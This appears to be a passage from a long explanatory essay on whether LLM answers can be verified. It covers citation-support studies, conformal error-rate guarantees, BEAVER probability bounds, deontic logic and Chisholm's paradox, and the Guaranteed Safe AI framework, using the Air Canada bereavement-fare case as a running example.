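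Even a real case that supports the claim may not be enough for a lawyer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority also has to fit the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings, and still be good law. In the 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, but cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck the law down.

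### Does the citation support the claim?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A list of links mainly helps answer the first question.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system built to answer the second question. A language model writes a question from a medical web page, and the model being tested answers it and cites sources. SourceCheckup then splits the answer into separate statements, downloads the sources, and has a language model compare each statement with each source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source supports it, and an answer is fully supported if all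 its statements are. In the 2024 version of the study, the comparing model's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three doctors 88 per cent of the time.

The published study covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search was among the best, but about 30 per cent of its statements had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. An unsupported statement can still be true, so these figures don't measure medical accuracy.

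A correct answer can also come with false references. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 exam in orthopaedic surgery, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, some of them in answers that were correct and well reasoned. A doctor might therefore reject good advice after checking its references, or wrongly trust the references after checking only the advice.

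Web search shows the same gap. A Columbia study in March 2025 found that AI search engines were wrong more than 60 per cent of the time when citing news (Nolan, 2025, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*). In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports. For the 11 leading models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

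More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool use from 2 calls to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79 to 17 per cent, and the share for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the unsupported claims. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages.

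These scores are probably somewhat harsh. The judge was a language model that the researchers had calibrated on 50 to 100 examples, and it marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. Newer models may do better, but the test shows that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim beside it.

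### What a signature proves

An assistant can faithfully report the content of an unreliable website, so *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures how credible the sources are separately from how well those sources support the answers.

Publishers can make sources more trustworthy by signing them digitally. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the document, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A successful check proves that the document came from the publisher and hasn't been altered since it was signed, provided that the key belongs to the publisher and nobody has stolen it. It doesn't prove that the publisher was right, that the document is still current, or that the model's answer follows from it.

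Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, combine signatures with other evidence. Their system compares medical claims with a database of 98 drug facts from nine sources. Each fact gets a score from 0 to 1, the average of five signals: a valid signature, the source's reputation, how recent the fact is, how complete its record of origin is, and how many independent sources confirm it. The World Health Organization's entry classing aspirin as an anti-inflammatory drug scores

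(1 + 0.95 + 0.85 + 1 + 0.02) / 5 ≈ 0.76.

The system returns "Verified" if the best supporting fact scores above 0.5 and beats the best contrary fact by more than 0.3. The aspirin claim passes, but a mistaken entry signed by the WHO would have scored almost the same, because only the last signal depends on other sources, and here it added 0.004 to the score.

In a stricter version, a fact without a valid signature scores zero, and Farrugia and Dingli prove that such a fact can never lead to a verdict. This is a formal guarantee, but its property *P* concerns where the evidence came from. In a trial with 50 medical claims, the system verified 30, rejected one and returned "Indeterminate" for 19. Abstaining that often is sensible with such a small database, but these counts don't show how many verdicts were right.

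### Where retrieval helps most

Retrieval works best when people have chosen the documents well. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* describes a test with 130 questions about clinical guidelines in neurology, each asked four times. Without documents, 60 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were correct, 12 per cent were wrong, and the rest were inaccurate. With documents, 87 per cent were correct and 4 per cent wrong. A system that searched the web instead was correct 67 per cent of the time and wrong 11 per cent, but it used a different model, which may explain part of the gap.

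Fact-checking shows a similar pattern. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models had to predict how professional fact-checkers had rated more than 6,000 political claims. The models did poorly even with web search, but did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence.

When a question is about a company's own rules, such as its refund policy, the current policy document is true by definition, whereas a neurology guideline can be wrong about the brain. This satisfies one of the two assumptions behind a guarantee, that the document is true. The company still has to make sure that the system uses the current version and finds every relevant clause. If the policy is short, the company can avoid the search by putting the whole text in the prompt.

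The remaining assumption is that the answer follows from the text. Software can check this, but not reliably, as the document-based checkers tested alongside Amazon's product showed. A policy document also establishes only what the policy is. Air Canada's webpage, for example, did not settle what the airline owed Jake Moffatt.

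## Can statistical methods guarantee an error rate?

Software that checks an answer against a document makes mistakes, but statistical methods can limit how often those mistakes reach users. The best known, *conformal prediction*, uses labelled examples to set a cut-off that keeps the average error rate on new examples of the same kind below a chosen target. This guarantee is formal and requires few assumptions, but it applies to the average over questions, so the system can still be unreliable on the kind of question a particular user asks.

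### From scores to a cut-off

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this method to the claims in a model's answer. The system splits the answer into separate claims, scores each for how likely it is to be true, deletes those with low scores and merges the rest into a new answer. Any scoring method can be used. The one that worked best in the paper's tests had the model answer the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim.

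To set the cut-off, people first label the claims in a set of *calibration* answers as correct or incorrect. Suppose one of these answers, about bereavement fares, contains four claims.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The airline has a reduced bereavement fare | 0.9 | Correct |
| It covers the death of a grandparent | 0.8 | Correct |
| You can apply after you have travelled | 0.6 | Incorrect |
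| You apply with an online form | 0.4 | Correct |

Suppose the system keeps only the claims that score above a cut-off, and call a cut-off safe if it removes every false claim. The lowest safe cut-off for this answer is 0.6, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. That cut-off also removes the correct claim about the form. For an answer without false claims, even the lowest possible cut-off is safe.

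The *n* calibration answers give *n* safe cut-offs, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>n</sub>*. For a target error rate *α*, the system applies this cut-off to new answers:

*q* = the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest of *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>n</sub>*,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 10 per cent, 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the system uses the 90th smallest cut-off.

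### Why the 90th smallest is enough

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, then

P(every retained claim is correct) ≥ 1 − *α*.

Cases are *exchangeable* if they are equally likely to arrive in any order, so nothing distinguishes the new case from the others. This is true, for example, if the calibration questions are a random sample of the questions that users will ask.

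The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, although nobody knows what it is. If all 100 cut-offs are different, exchangeability means that the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 90 per cent chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which is the cut-off in use. In that case, the cut-off in use is safe for the new answer, and every claim that the system retains is correct. This proof does not depend on how good the language model or the scores are. The chance is exactly 90 per cent here, so users should expect an error rate close to the target, not well below it.

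The formula uses *n* + 1 instead of *n* to allow for the new case, which matters when labelled examples are scarce. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a conformal rule for flagging citations that don't support the text beside them, with a target of catching 90 per cent of them. With 25 calibration cases, a cut-off without the *n* + 1 correction caught 85 per cent, while the conformal cut-off caught 92 per cent. The second figure matches the theory, since ⌈26 × 0.9⌉ = 24 and 24/26 is about 92 per cent. With around 200 cases, the correction made little difference.

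Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 30 to 80 per cent, and the method kept about half of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose from 75 to 95 per cent. The theorem applies in the same way to newer models.

### Reliable on average, unreliable on some questions

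Suppose a system is 95 per cent reliable on 80 per cent of the questions and 70 per cent reliable on the rest. Its average reliability is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

The guarantee holds for the average across questions, but someone who asks one of the harder questions has a 30 per cent chance of getting an answer with a false claim. This is the aggregate-instance gap that Kong and colleagues describe for test scores.

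The 90 per cent is also an average over the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low, and the system will then miss its target for as long as it uses that cut-off. With 99 calibration answers, the standard deviation of the true reliability is about three percentage points. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into calibration and test halves, the measured reliability had a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because the test halves were small.

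### Empty answers and imperfect labels

If the cut-off is high enough, the filter deletes every claim. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct under the theorem. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can make a system look better than it is. If half of all answers are empty and 10 per cent of all answers contain an error, then 20 per cent of the non-empty answers contain one. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure how many answers are non-empty and how many of those are free of errors. They tested the filter on biographies, mathematics problems and real search queries, giving the models a reference text for each. On the biographies, every scoring method they compared deleted many correct claims when the target was high.

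Deleting claims can also remove information the reader needs. Suppose a chatbot wrote that the airline has a bereavement fare and that customers must apply before they travel. If the filter deleted the second claim because of a low score, Moffatt would have read only that the fare exists, which is true but would not have warned him about the deadline. The filter can't add a missing condition, because it only removes text. In these systems, a language model merges the remaining claims, and the guarantee holds only if it neither adds nor drops any.

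The word "correct" in the theorem means "labelled as correct". Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, and counted subjective claims as correct. They did the labelling themselves because they had found many errors in paid crowd-workers' labels from earlier studies. Chen and colleagues used a small language model, gpt-5-nano, to label claims and compared a sample of its labels with human ones. Errors in the labels weaken the guarantee. If 5 per cent of answers retain a false claim that was labelled as correct, a guaranteed error rate of 10 per cent could be as high as 15 per cent.

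### Separate guarantees for different questions

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) address the problem of averages with a guarantee that holds for each type of question. The simplest way to get one is to calibrate separately for each type. In the example above, the easy and hard questions would each have their own cut-off, and the system would be at least 90 per cent reliable on both. It would delete fewer claims from answers to easy questions and more from answers to hard ones.

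This works only for types that developers define in advance and that the system can recognise in use. Each type also needs its own labelled answers, so 20 types with 99 answers each would require 1,980. Within a type, the guarantee is again an average, so an airline could calibrate separately for refund questions and still do badly on those about refunds for bereaved passengers. Finer types would help, but no developer can collect a calibration set for every question.

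### Reasoning chains

Filtering claims one at a time is unsuitable for step-by-step reasoning, because a step may depend on an earlier one that the filter has deleted. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents CROP, which instead gives each step a risk score and keeps every step before the first one whose score is above a cut-off.

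In one example, Adam spends $100 on rocks at $5 each and sells 60 per cent of them for $7 each. A model correctly worked out that he bought 20 rocks and sold 12 of them for $84. It then subtracted $84 from $140, the amount he would have received for all 20, and concluded that he had lost $56. CROP kept the correct steps and withheld the rest. When another model continued from the retained steps, it subtracted $84 from the $100 he had spent and got the right answer, a loss of $16.

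CROP uses the highest cut-off for which

(1 + number of calibration chains with an error in the retained part) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 99 calibration chains and a target of 5 per cent, at most four of the chains may have an error in the part that is kept. The theorem only requires whole chains to be exchangeable, so the steps within a chain can depend on one another in any way.

The table compares risk scores from a model trained to judge reasoning steps with scores from a random number generator, both at a target of 5 per cent. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems.

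| Source of scores | Arithmetic: steps kept | Arithmetic: error rate | GSM8K: steps kept | GSM8K: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 97.5% | 4.2% | 81.7% | 5.1% |
| Random numbers | 62.0% | 4.6% | 27.2% | 4.3% |

Random scores met the target as well as the trained model's scores did, within the variation between test samples, but they kept far fewer steps. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a conformal guarantee for a checker that can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, so a buyer should ask how much of each answer the checker keeps.

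The low error rates are also due in large part to the many chains that had no errors before filtering. In the arithmetic test, only about 8 per cent of the chains contained an error. For faulty chains, where users most need the filter, Cheung and colleagues found that the retained part contained an error 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on how early the first error came.

The guarantee doesn't cover anything a model writes after the retained steps. In another example, CROP kept 14 correct steps and withheld the false calculation 3 × 47 + 12 = 147 (the correct result is 153). A second model, which hadn't seen that calculation, made the same mistake.

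### Retrieval systems

Developers of retrieval systems can use the same method to decide how many passages to retrieve. Chen and colleagues describe Conflare, a system that calibrates its search so that the retrieved passages contain the answer with a chosen probability. Another system, TRAQ, calibrates both the search and the model's answers, and returns a set of possible answers that should include a correct one. If the search fails on at most 5 per cent of questions and the answering stage on at most another 5 per cent, the set contains a correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time.

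In its original form, conformal prediction returns a set of answers, which can also be too broad to be useful. A set containing both "Yes, you can apply after travelling" and "No, you can't" is certain to include the right answer, but it doesn't help the customer.

### When the questions change

Exchangeability is often the hardest assumption to maintain in practice. An airline might calibrate its chatbot in spring, when most customers ask about baggage, and then use it in summer, when most ask about cancelled flights. Switching to a new language model or changing the fare rules could also break the assumption.

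Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated a system on multiple-choice questions in one subject and tested it on questions in another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The system returned a set of options that was supposed to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. All 16 open models fell well below 90 per cent on some pairs, and several fell below it, though not always by much, on more than half of the pairs. These models are now old, but a better model would not make questions from two subjects exchangeable.

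A method can miss its target error rate even when the calibration and test questions are both mathematical. When Cheung and colleagues calibrated CROP on arithmetic and applied it to the word problems in GSM8K, the error rate was 14.8 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent.

Chen and colleagues tested a change of model instead, calibrating their filter on labelled claims from GPT-4 and then using it on answers from a smaller open model, Qwen3-4B. The filter's reliability could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by deleting many more correct claims, and those methods were less dependable with other models.

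In a harsher test, the researchers replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the correct claims with plausible false ones. Reliability fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored reliability to the target but left many more answers empty. In practice, developers wouldn't know how many to add, and when the researchers added too few, reliability stayed far below the target.

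As a partial remedy, Lin and colleagues propose giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Suppose baggage makes up 10 per cent of the calibration questions but 50 per cent of the new ones. Each baggage question then counts five times as much as before, and each of the others about 0.56 times as much. In practice, questions don't fall into such neat categories, so a program learns to distinguish calibration questions from new ones, and its estimates are used to set the weights. The developers need a batch of new questions for this, but not the answers.

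Reweighting raised the median reliability of all 16 models and made severe shortfalls less common, but it also made the sets of options somewhat larger. It did not restore the full guarantee. The theorem of Lin and colleagues guarantees 90 per cent minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave on the old and new questions. Measuring that gap requires labelled answers to the new questions. Reweighting also can't help if the right answer to the same question has changed, as it would if the airline started to accept applications after travel. Lin and colleagues note that the method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès can also handle changes in the questions, but only if someone specifies the form of the change, which they consider infeasible for ordinary-language prompts.

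The dependable remedy is to label new examples and recalibrate. The citation checker in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* missed its target when the unsupported citations were harder to recognise than those in the calibration set. After recalibration it met the target again, but it flagged more citations for human review.

### Calculating what a model will write

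*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) offers a different kind of guarantee that needs no calibration data. It calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a given model's output will meet a constraint. These bounds are certain, whereas a bound from a random sample always has some chance of being wrong.

The calculation is possible because a language model gives an explicit probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of all outputs that meet the constraint, but there are far too many. Even a vocabulary of 15 tokens allows 759,375 sequences of five tokens, and real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands or more.

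BEAVER reduces the work by considering only *prefix-closed* constraints: once a partial output has broken one, no continuation can repair it. An example is the constraint that the output never contains rm, the command that deletes files. As soon as rm appears, BEAVER can discard every output that begins that way.

Suresh and colleagues illustrate the search with a toy model that has to write a command for listing the files in a folder. A safe command must not delete files, change permissions or open the system's password file.

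1. At the start, nothing is known, so the bounds are 0 and 1.
2. BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible first tokens. The unsafe ones, such as rm, have a total probability of 0.1, and BEAVER discards them. Stopping immediately has a probability of 0.01 and counts as safe, because an empty command does no harm. The bounds are now 0.01 and 0.9.
3. BEAVER picks the most probable unfinished output, which is "ls", the listing command, and runs the model again to see how it might continue. It discards the unsafe continuations and records any output that is finished. The bounds are now 0.045 and 0.82.
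4. It repeats this step with the most probable output that is still unfinished. After ten runs of the model, the bounds are 0.7 and 0.8.

At every stage,

lower bound = total probability of the finished safe outputs,

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unfinished outputs that are still safe.

The true probability must lie between the two bounds, because every finished output in the total is safe, every discarded one is unsafe, and the unfinished ones could turn out either way. BEAVER can therefore stop at any time with valid bounds, and running it longer can only narrow them.

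Sampling complete outputs is less efficient. In the same example, ten samples took 34 runs of the model and produced only four different outputs, which gave bounds of 0.448 and 0.93. In tests of real models on leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and solving mathematics problems, BEAVER's bounds were six to eight times tighter than those from sampling for the same amount of computing. It also identified three to four times as many high-risk cases.

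Each BEAVER result applies to one model, one exact prompt and one setting for how the model picks tokens, so the bounds no longer apply if a user rewords the request. A conformal guarantee covers many questions on average, while BEAVER covers the many outputs a model might produce for a single prompt. BEAVER is most useful for assessing a model before release, because once an output exists, the program that tests the constraint can check that output directly.

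The bounds show how likely a model's output is to meet a constraint, so they can establish its truth only if the constraint excludes false statements. In the mathematics test, the researchers had the right answers and could build them into the constraint. An airline that wanted to rule out false statements about refunds would need a program that recognised every false statement, however the model phrased it. Without such a program, BEAVER could show that a chatbot is at least 99 per cent likely to give a deadline of 90 days, but not whether that was the airline's policy.

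## Can an answer be guaranteed to be ethical?

Even a program that could detect every false statement about refunds could not determine whether an airline ought to pay a refund. Suppose an employee asks a language model whether Air Canada should compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake, and the model answers "yes". Someone who vouches for that answer could be making any of three claims.

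- *It complies with a written code.* The code might require the company to honour what its agents tell customers.
- *It follows from a stated ethical theory.* One such theory holds that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.
- *It is right.* The airline really ought to pay.

A solver can prove that the code and the facts of the case entail the answer, just as it can for a company policy. It can do the same with a theory, although the theory of well-being would also need estimates of how much the money matters to Moffatt and to the airline. But a proof guarantees that the answer is right only if its premises are right. An airline's records can show when Moffatt flew, but no record can show whether well-being is all that matters. Still, anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one premise.

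### Acting only with a proof of permission

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, proposed using it to control robots. People choose an ethical code and express it in a deontic logic. The robot performs an action only if it can prove that the code permits that action. The researchers had already encoded one such logic in a proof system called Athena and demonstrated it on an example.

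If the prover is sound, every action the robot takes complies with the formal code. But the robot does nothing when it fails to find a proof, and doing nothing can be wrong. A care robot that can't prove it is permitted to call an ambulance could let a patient die, whereas a chatbot that abstains usually causes little harm.

Sometimes every option violates an ethical principle, as might happen when an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) ranks the principles so that the agent can still choose. It verifies the agent's choices with *model checking*, in which a program examines every state that a system can reach.

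| Landing site | Principle that landing there would break | Rank of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Field with walkers | Don't endanger people | 1 |
| Car park with empty cars | Don't damage property | 2 |
| Closed runway | Don't break air traffic rules | 3 |

The aircraft should choose the runway. A model checker can prove that the aircraft never picks a site when its information includes another that breaks only a less important principle. But if its camera missed the walkers, it would land in the field, because that would seem to break no principle. The theorem would still hold, because it concerns the aircraft's choice given its information. The proof also assumes the ranking of principles. Few people would object to putting lives before property, but many rankings are more controversial.

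*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot with a separate "governor" that predicts the likely outcome of each option and removes the less ethical ones. A governor for a language model would have to predict what people will do with an answer, which is much harder than predicting where a robot will move.

### How reasonable duties produce a contradiction

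All of these guarantees depend on a suitable logic, and the best-known deontic logic has a serious flaw. Standard deontic logic writes O*p* for "it ought to be the case that *p*" and ¬*p* for "not *p*". Its main principles are:

- **K:** if O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*.
- **D:** O*p* and O¬*p* are never both true.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a case that this logic can't handle. The version below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*.

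| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O*g* |
| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(*g* → *t*) |
| 3 | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬*g* → O¬*t* |
| 4 | He doesn't go. | ¬*g* |

Sentences 1 and 2 entail O*t* by principle K, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. Sentences 3 and 4 entail O¬*t*, so he ought not to tell them. Principle D rules out having both duties, so the four formulas cannot all be true.

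The four sentences seem consistent in English. Sentence 3 is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls a contrary-to-duty obligation, a rule for what to do after failing in another duty. Rules about apologies, fines and compensation are of this kind. Air Canada should not have misled Moffatt, but since it did, it had to pay him.

Rewriting sentence 3 as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) doesn't help, because it then follows from sentence 1 alone and adds nothing. O(¬*g* → *t*) also follows from sentence 1, so Jones couldn't use the logic to decide what to do if he stays at home. Abandoning principle D doesn't help either. O*t* and O¬*t* together entail O(*t* and ¬*t*), and since a contradiction entails everything, Jones would have a duty to do everything, including burning down his neighbours' house.

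Other logics treat "if *p*, then it ought to be that *q*" as a single unit, O(*q*/*p*). In one version, this means that *q* is true in all the best situations in which *p* is true. In the best situations overall, Jones goes and tells his neighbours. In the best situations in which he stays at home, he doesn't tell them he is coming. These two statements are compatible, so the contradiction disappears. The drawback is that the fact that Jones stays at home no longer implies that he ought not to say he is coming.

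Allowing that inference in every case causes a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that if Doe does kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If Doe is in fact going to kill her, the inference gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still choose not to kill her. A compromise is to allow the inference only when the condition holds and nobody can change that. Some proposed repairs have other odd results, such as a duty both to keep a promise and to apologise for breaking it. According to *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014), half a century of constant attention had not produced a definitive solution.

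### A proof that someone ought to kill Mary

A developer can at least test a logic before relying on it. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, describe LogiKEy, a framework for trying out different deontic logics and ethical theories in the proof assistant Isabelle. One of their examples combines European data protection law with a customer agreement:

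- A company must process personal data lawfully.
- If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them.
- It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, the theorem prover Isabelle proved both that the company ought to erase Peter's data and that it ought not to. It then proved that someone ought to kill Mary, who isn't mentioned in any of the rules. Isabelle was working correctly, but the premises were contradictory in that logic, so they entailed every conclusion. A robot allowed to perform any action it could prove permissible would therefore have been allowed to kill Mary.

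Benzmüller and colleagues then entered the same rules in system E, a logic that uses the O(*q*/*p*) form. This time Isabelle found a situation that satisfied all the rules, which shows that they are consistent. It also found a counterexample to the claim that they imply a duty to kill Mary. But system E doesn't generally allow the step from a fact to an unconditional duty, so the software would need another rule to conclude that the company ought to erase Peter's data now.

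This kind of test can reveal rules that conflict, but bad rules can still pass if they are consistent with each other. For example, a code could require companies to sell their customers' medical records without contradicting itself.

LogiKEy can also check whether a conclusion follows from an ethical theory. One case study concerns an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which runs roughly as follows:

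1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Benzmüller and David Fuenmayor derived the conclusion in Isabelle, and automated provers helped them find and fix some minor problems in the argument. Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. The formal proof doesn't end the dispute, because a critic can still reject one of the axioms, but the critic now has to identify which one.

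In the formal version of the theory, "freedom and well-being" and "interferes with" are symbols whose only meaning comes from a few axioms. To apply the theory to a customer's question, someone would still have to judge whether, for example, refusing Moffatt a refund interfered with his well-being.

### Valid explanations of wrong verdicts

A language model can supply the missing facts that connect a situation to a moral principle. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Logic-Explainer, a system that explains why an action is wrong. The model, GPT-3.5, names the norm that the action violates and writes an explanation, which it then translates into logic. A solver tries to prove from the explanation that the action violates a norm. If it can't, or if it proves a violation of a different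 norm, the system keeps the facts that the solver used and has the model add missing ones and reconsider its verdict. The system then tries the proof again.

One example is the sentence "I crushed the frog". Under a built-in rule, physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. The model supplied the facts that a frog is an animal, that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. No fact linked a pushing force to physical harm, but the solver accepts approximate matches between words. It scored the similarity of the two terms at 0.823, above its threshold of 0.5, and completed the proof. By the same reasoning, gently pushing a cat off a keyboard could count as physical harm to an animal.

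The researchers tested the system on 166 easy and 145 hard statements. The table shows how often the solver accepted the explanation and how well the system identified the violated norms, as a macro F1 score out of 100.

| | Easy: explanations accepted | Easy: score | Hard: explanations accepted | Hard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a step-by-step prompt | 22.9% | 54.5 | 10.3% | 54.1 |
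| Logic-Explainer, no revision | 40.4% | 52.8 | 31.7% | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, three revisions | 65.1% | 57.6 | 55.2% | 58.6 |
| People | – | 85.1 | – | 83.4 |

On the hard statements, three rounds of revision raised the share of accepted explanations by more than 23 percentage points, but the score hardly changed. The solver accepts an explanation when it derives the same violation that the model named, and both can be wrong. Revision also cut the share of accepted explanations with unnecessary premises from 78 to 6 per cent on these statements, which makes the explanations easier for a person to check.

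Models newer than GPT-3.5 would probably score higher. But the score measures only agreement with three annotators' labels, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that people from other cultures might judge the same statements differently. They also say their system can't reason precisely about moral dilemmas.

### What a written code leaves open

Better provers won't remove the main difficulties of writing an ethical code. One is that some of its most important words will be vague. The tribunal in Moffatt's case asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. A formula can contain a symbol called ReasonableCare, but someone still has to decide whether linking to the correct webpage was enough.

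Exceptions are hard to handle in ordinary logic because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a hospital's code entails that a chatbot must not disclose a patient's records, it still entails this after someone adds that the patient is unconscious and a paramedic needs to know about her allergies. The hospital can try to list every exception in advance, or it can use a logic with *defeasible* rules, which apply unless something overrides them. With defeasible rules, it has to decide what overrides what.

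Duties can also conflict. Principle D rules this out, so standard deontic logic produces a contradiction when a doctor has promised to be in two places at once. Other logics can represent both duties without contradiction, but that doesn't by itself determine which promise the doctor should keep. Ranking the duties would determine it, but choosing the ranking is a moral decision.

Developers could base the code on what the people affected say they value, but Dennis and Fisher (2024) do not believe this is sufficient to guarantee that a machine's ethics are correct. Some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and even unanimity wouldn't be sufficient, because everyone consulted might approve of a policy that mistreats outsiders.

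Despite these problems, explicit rules have an advantage over a model's unexplained judgement, because people can inspect and contest them. If a code puts property before lives, a critic can point to the line that does so and demand a change. Software can also help find consequences of the rules that a reader would miss, such as the duty to kill Mary.

OpenAI relies more on judgement. Its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, is written in ordinary language, so a solver can't work directly from its text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework", using "formal" to mean something like "official". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial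 AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Models are meant to serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and ordinarily to treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

A model with good judgement could help the paramedic even if nobody had written an exception for her. But nobody can prove in advance that its answer will comply, because compliance depends on how well it weighs the values. The public can read and criticise the Spec, as they could a formal code, but they have to test the models to learn how the models apply it. A developer could combine the two approaches by using a checker to enforce a few exact prohibitions, such as never revealing a password, and leaving the rest to the model.

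### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for formal assurance would cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI needs quantitative guarantees, which testing alone can't provide. Their approach has three components, and they grade possible versions of each by how much safety that version would provide if it worked.

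| Component | Purpose | A low level | The highest level described |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what would happen as a result of an output | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |
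| Verifier | Establishes how reliably the system meets the specification in the world model | 1: improvised tests | 10: a proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

One of their examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before anyone makes them. The world model relates a molecule's structure to disease, and the specification requires the AI to reject sequences that could be used to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. For each sequence, the AI has to verify that the risk of harmful uses is below a cautiously chosen limit. They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier tests the system and can calculate how much remains untested. From level 9 up, it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure.

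Any such limit depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the model. If the model has at most probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *ε* is one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Developers would also need evidence that *ε* was that small.

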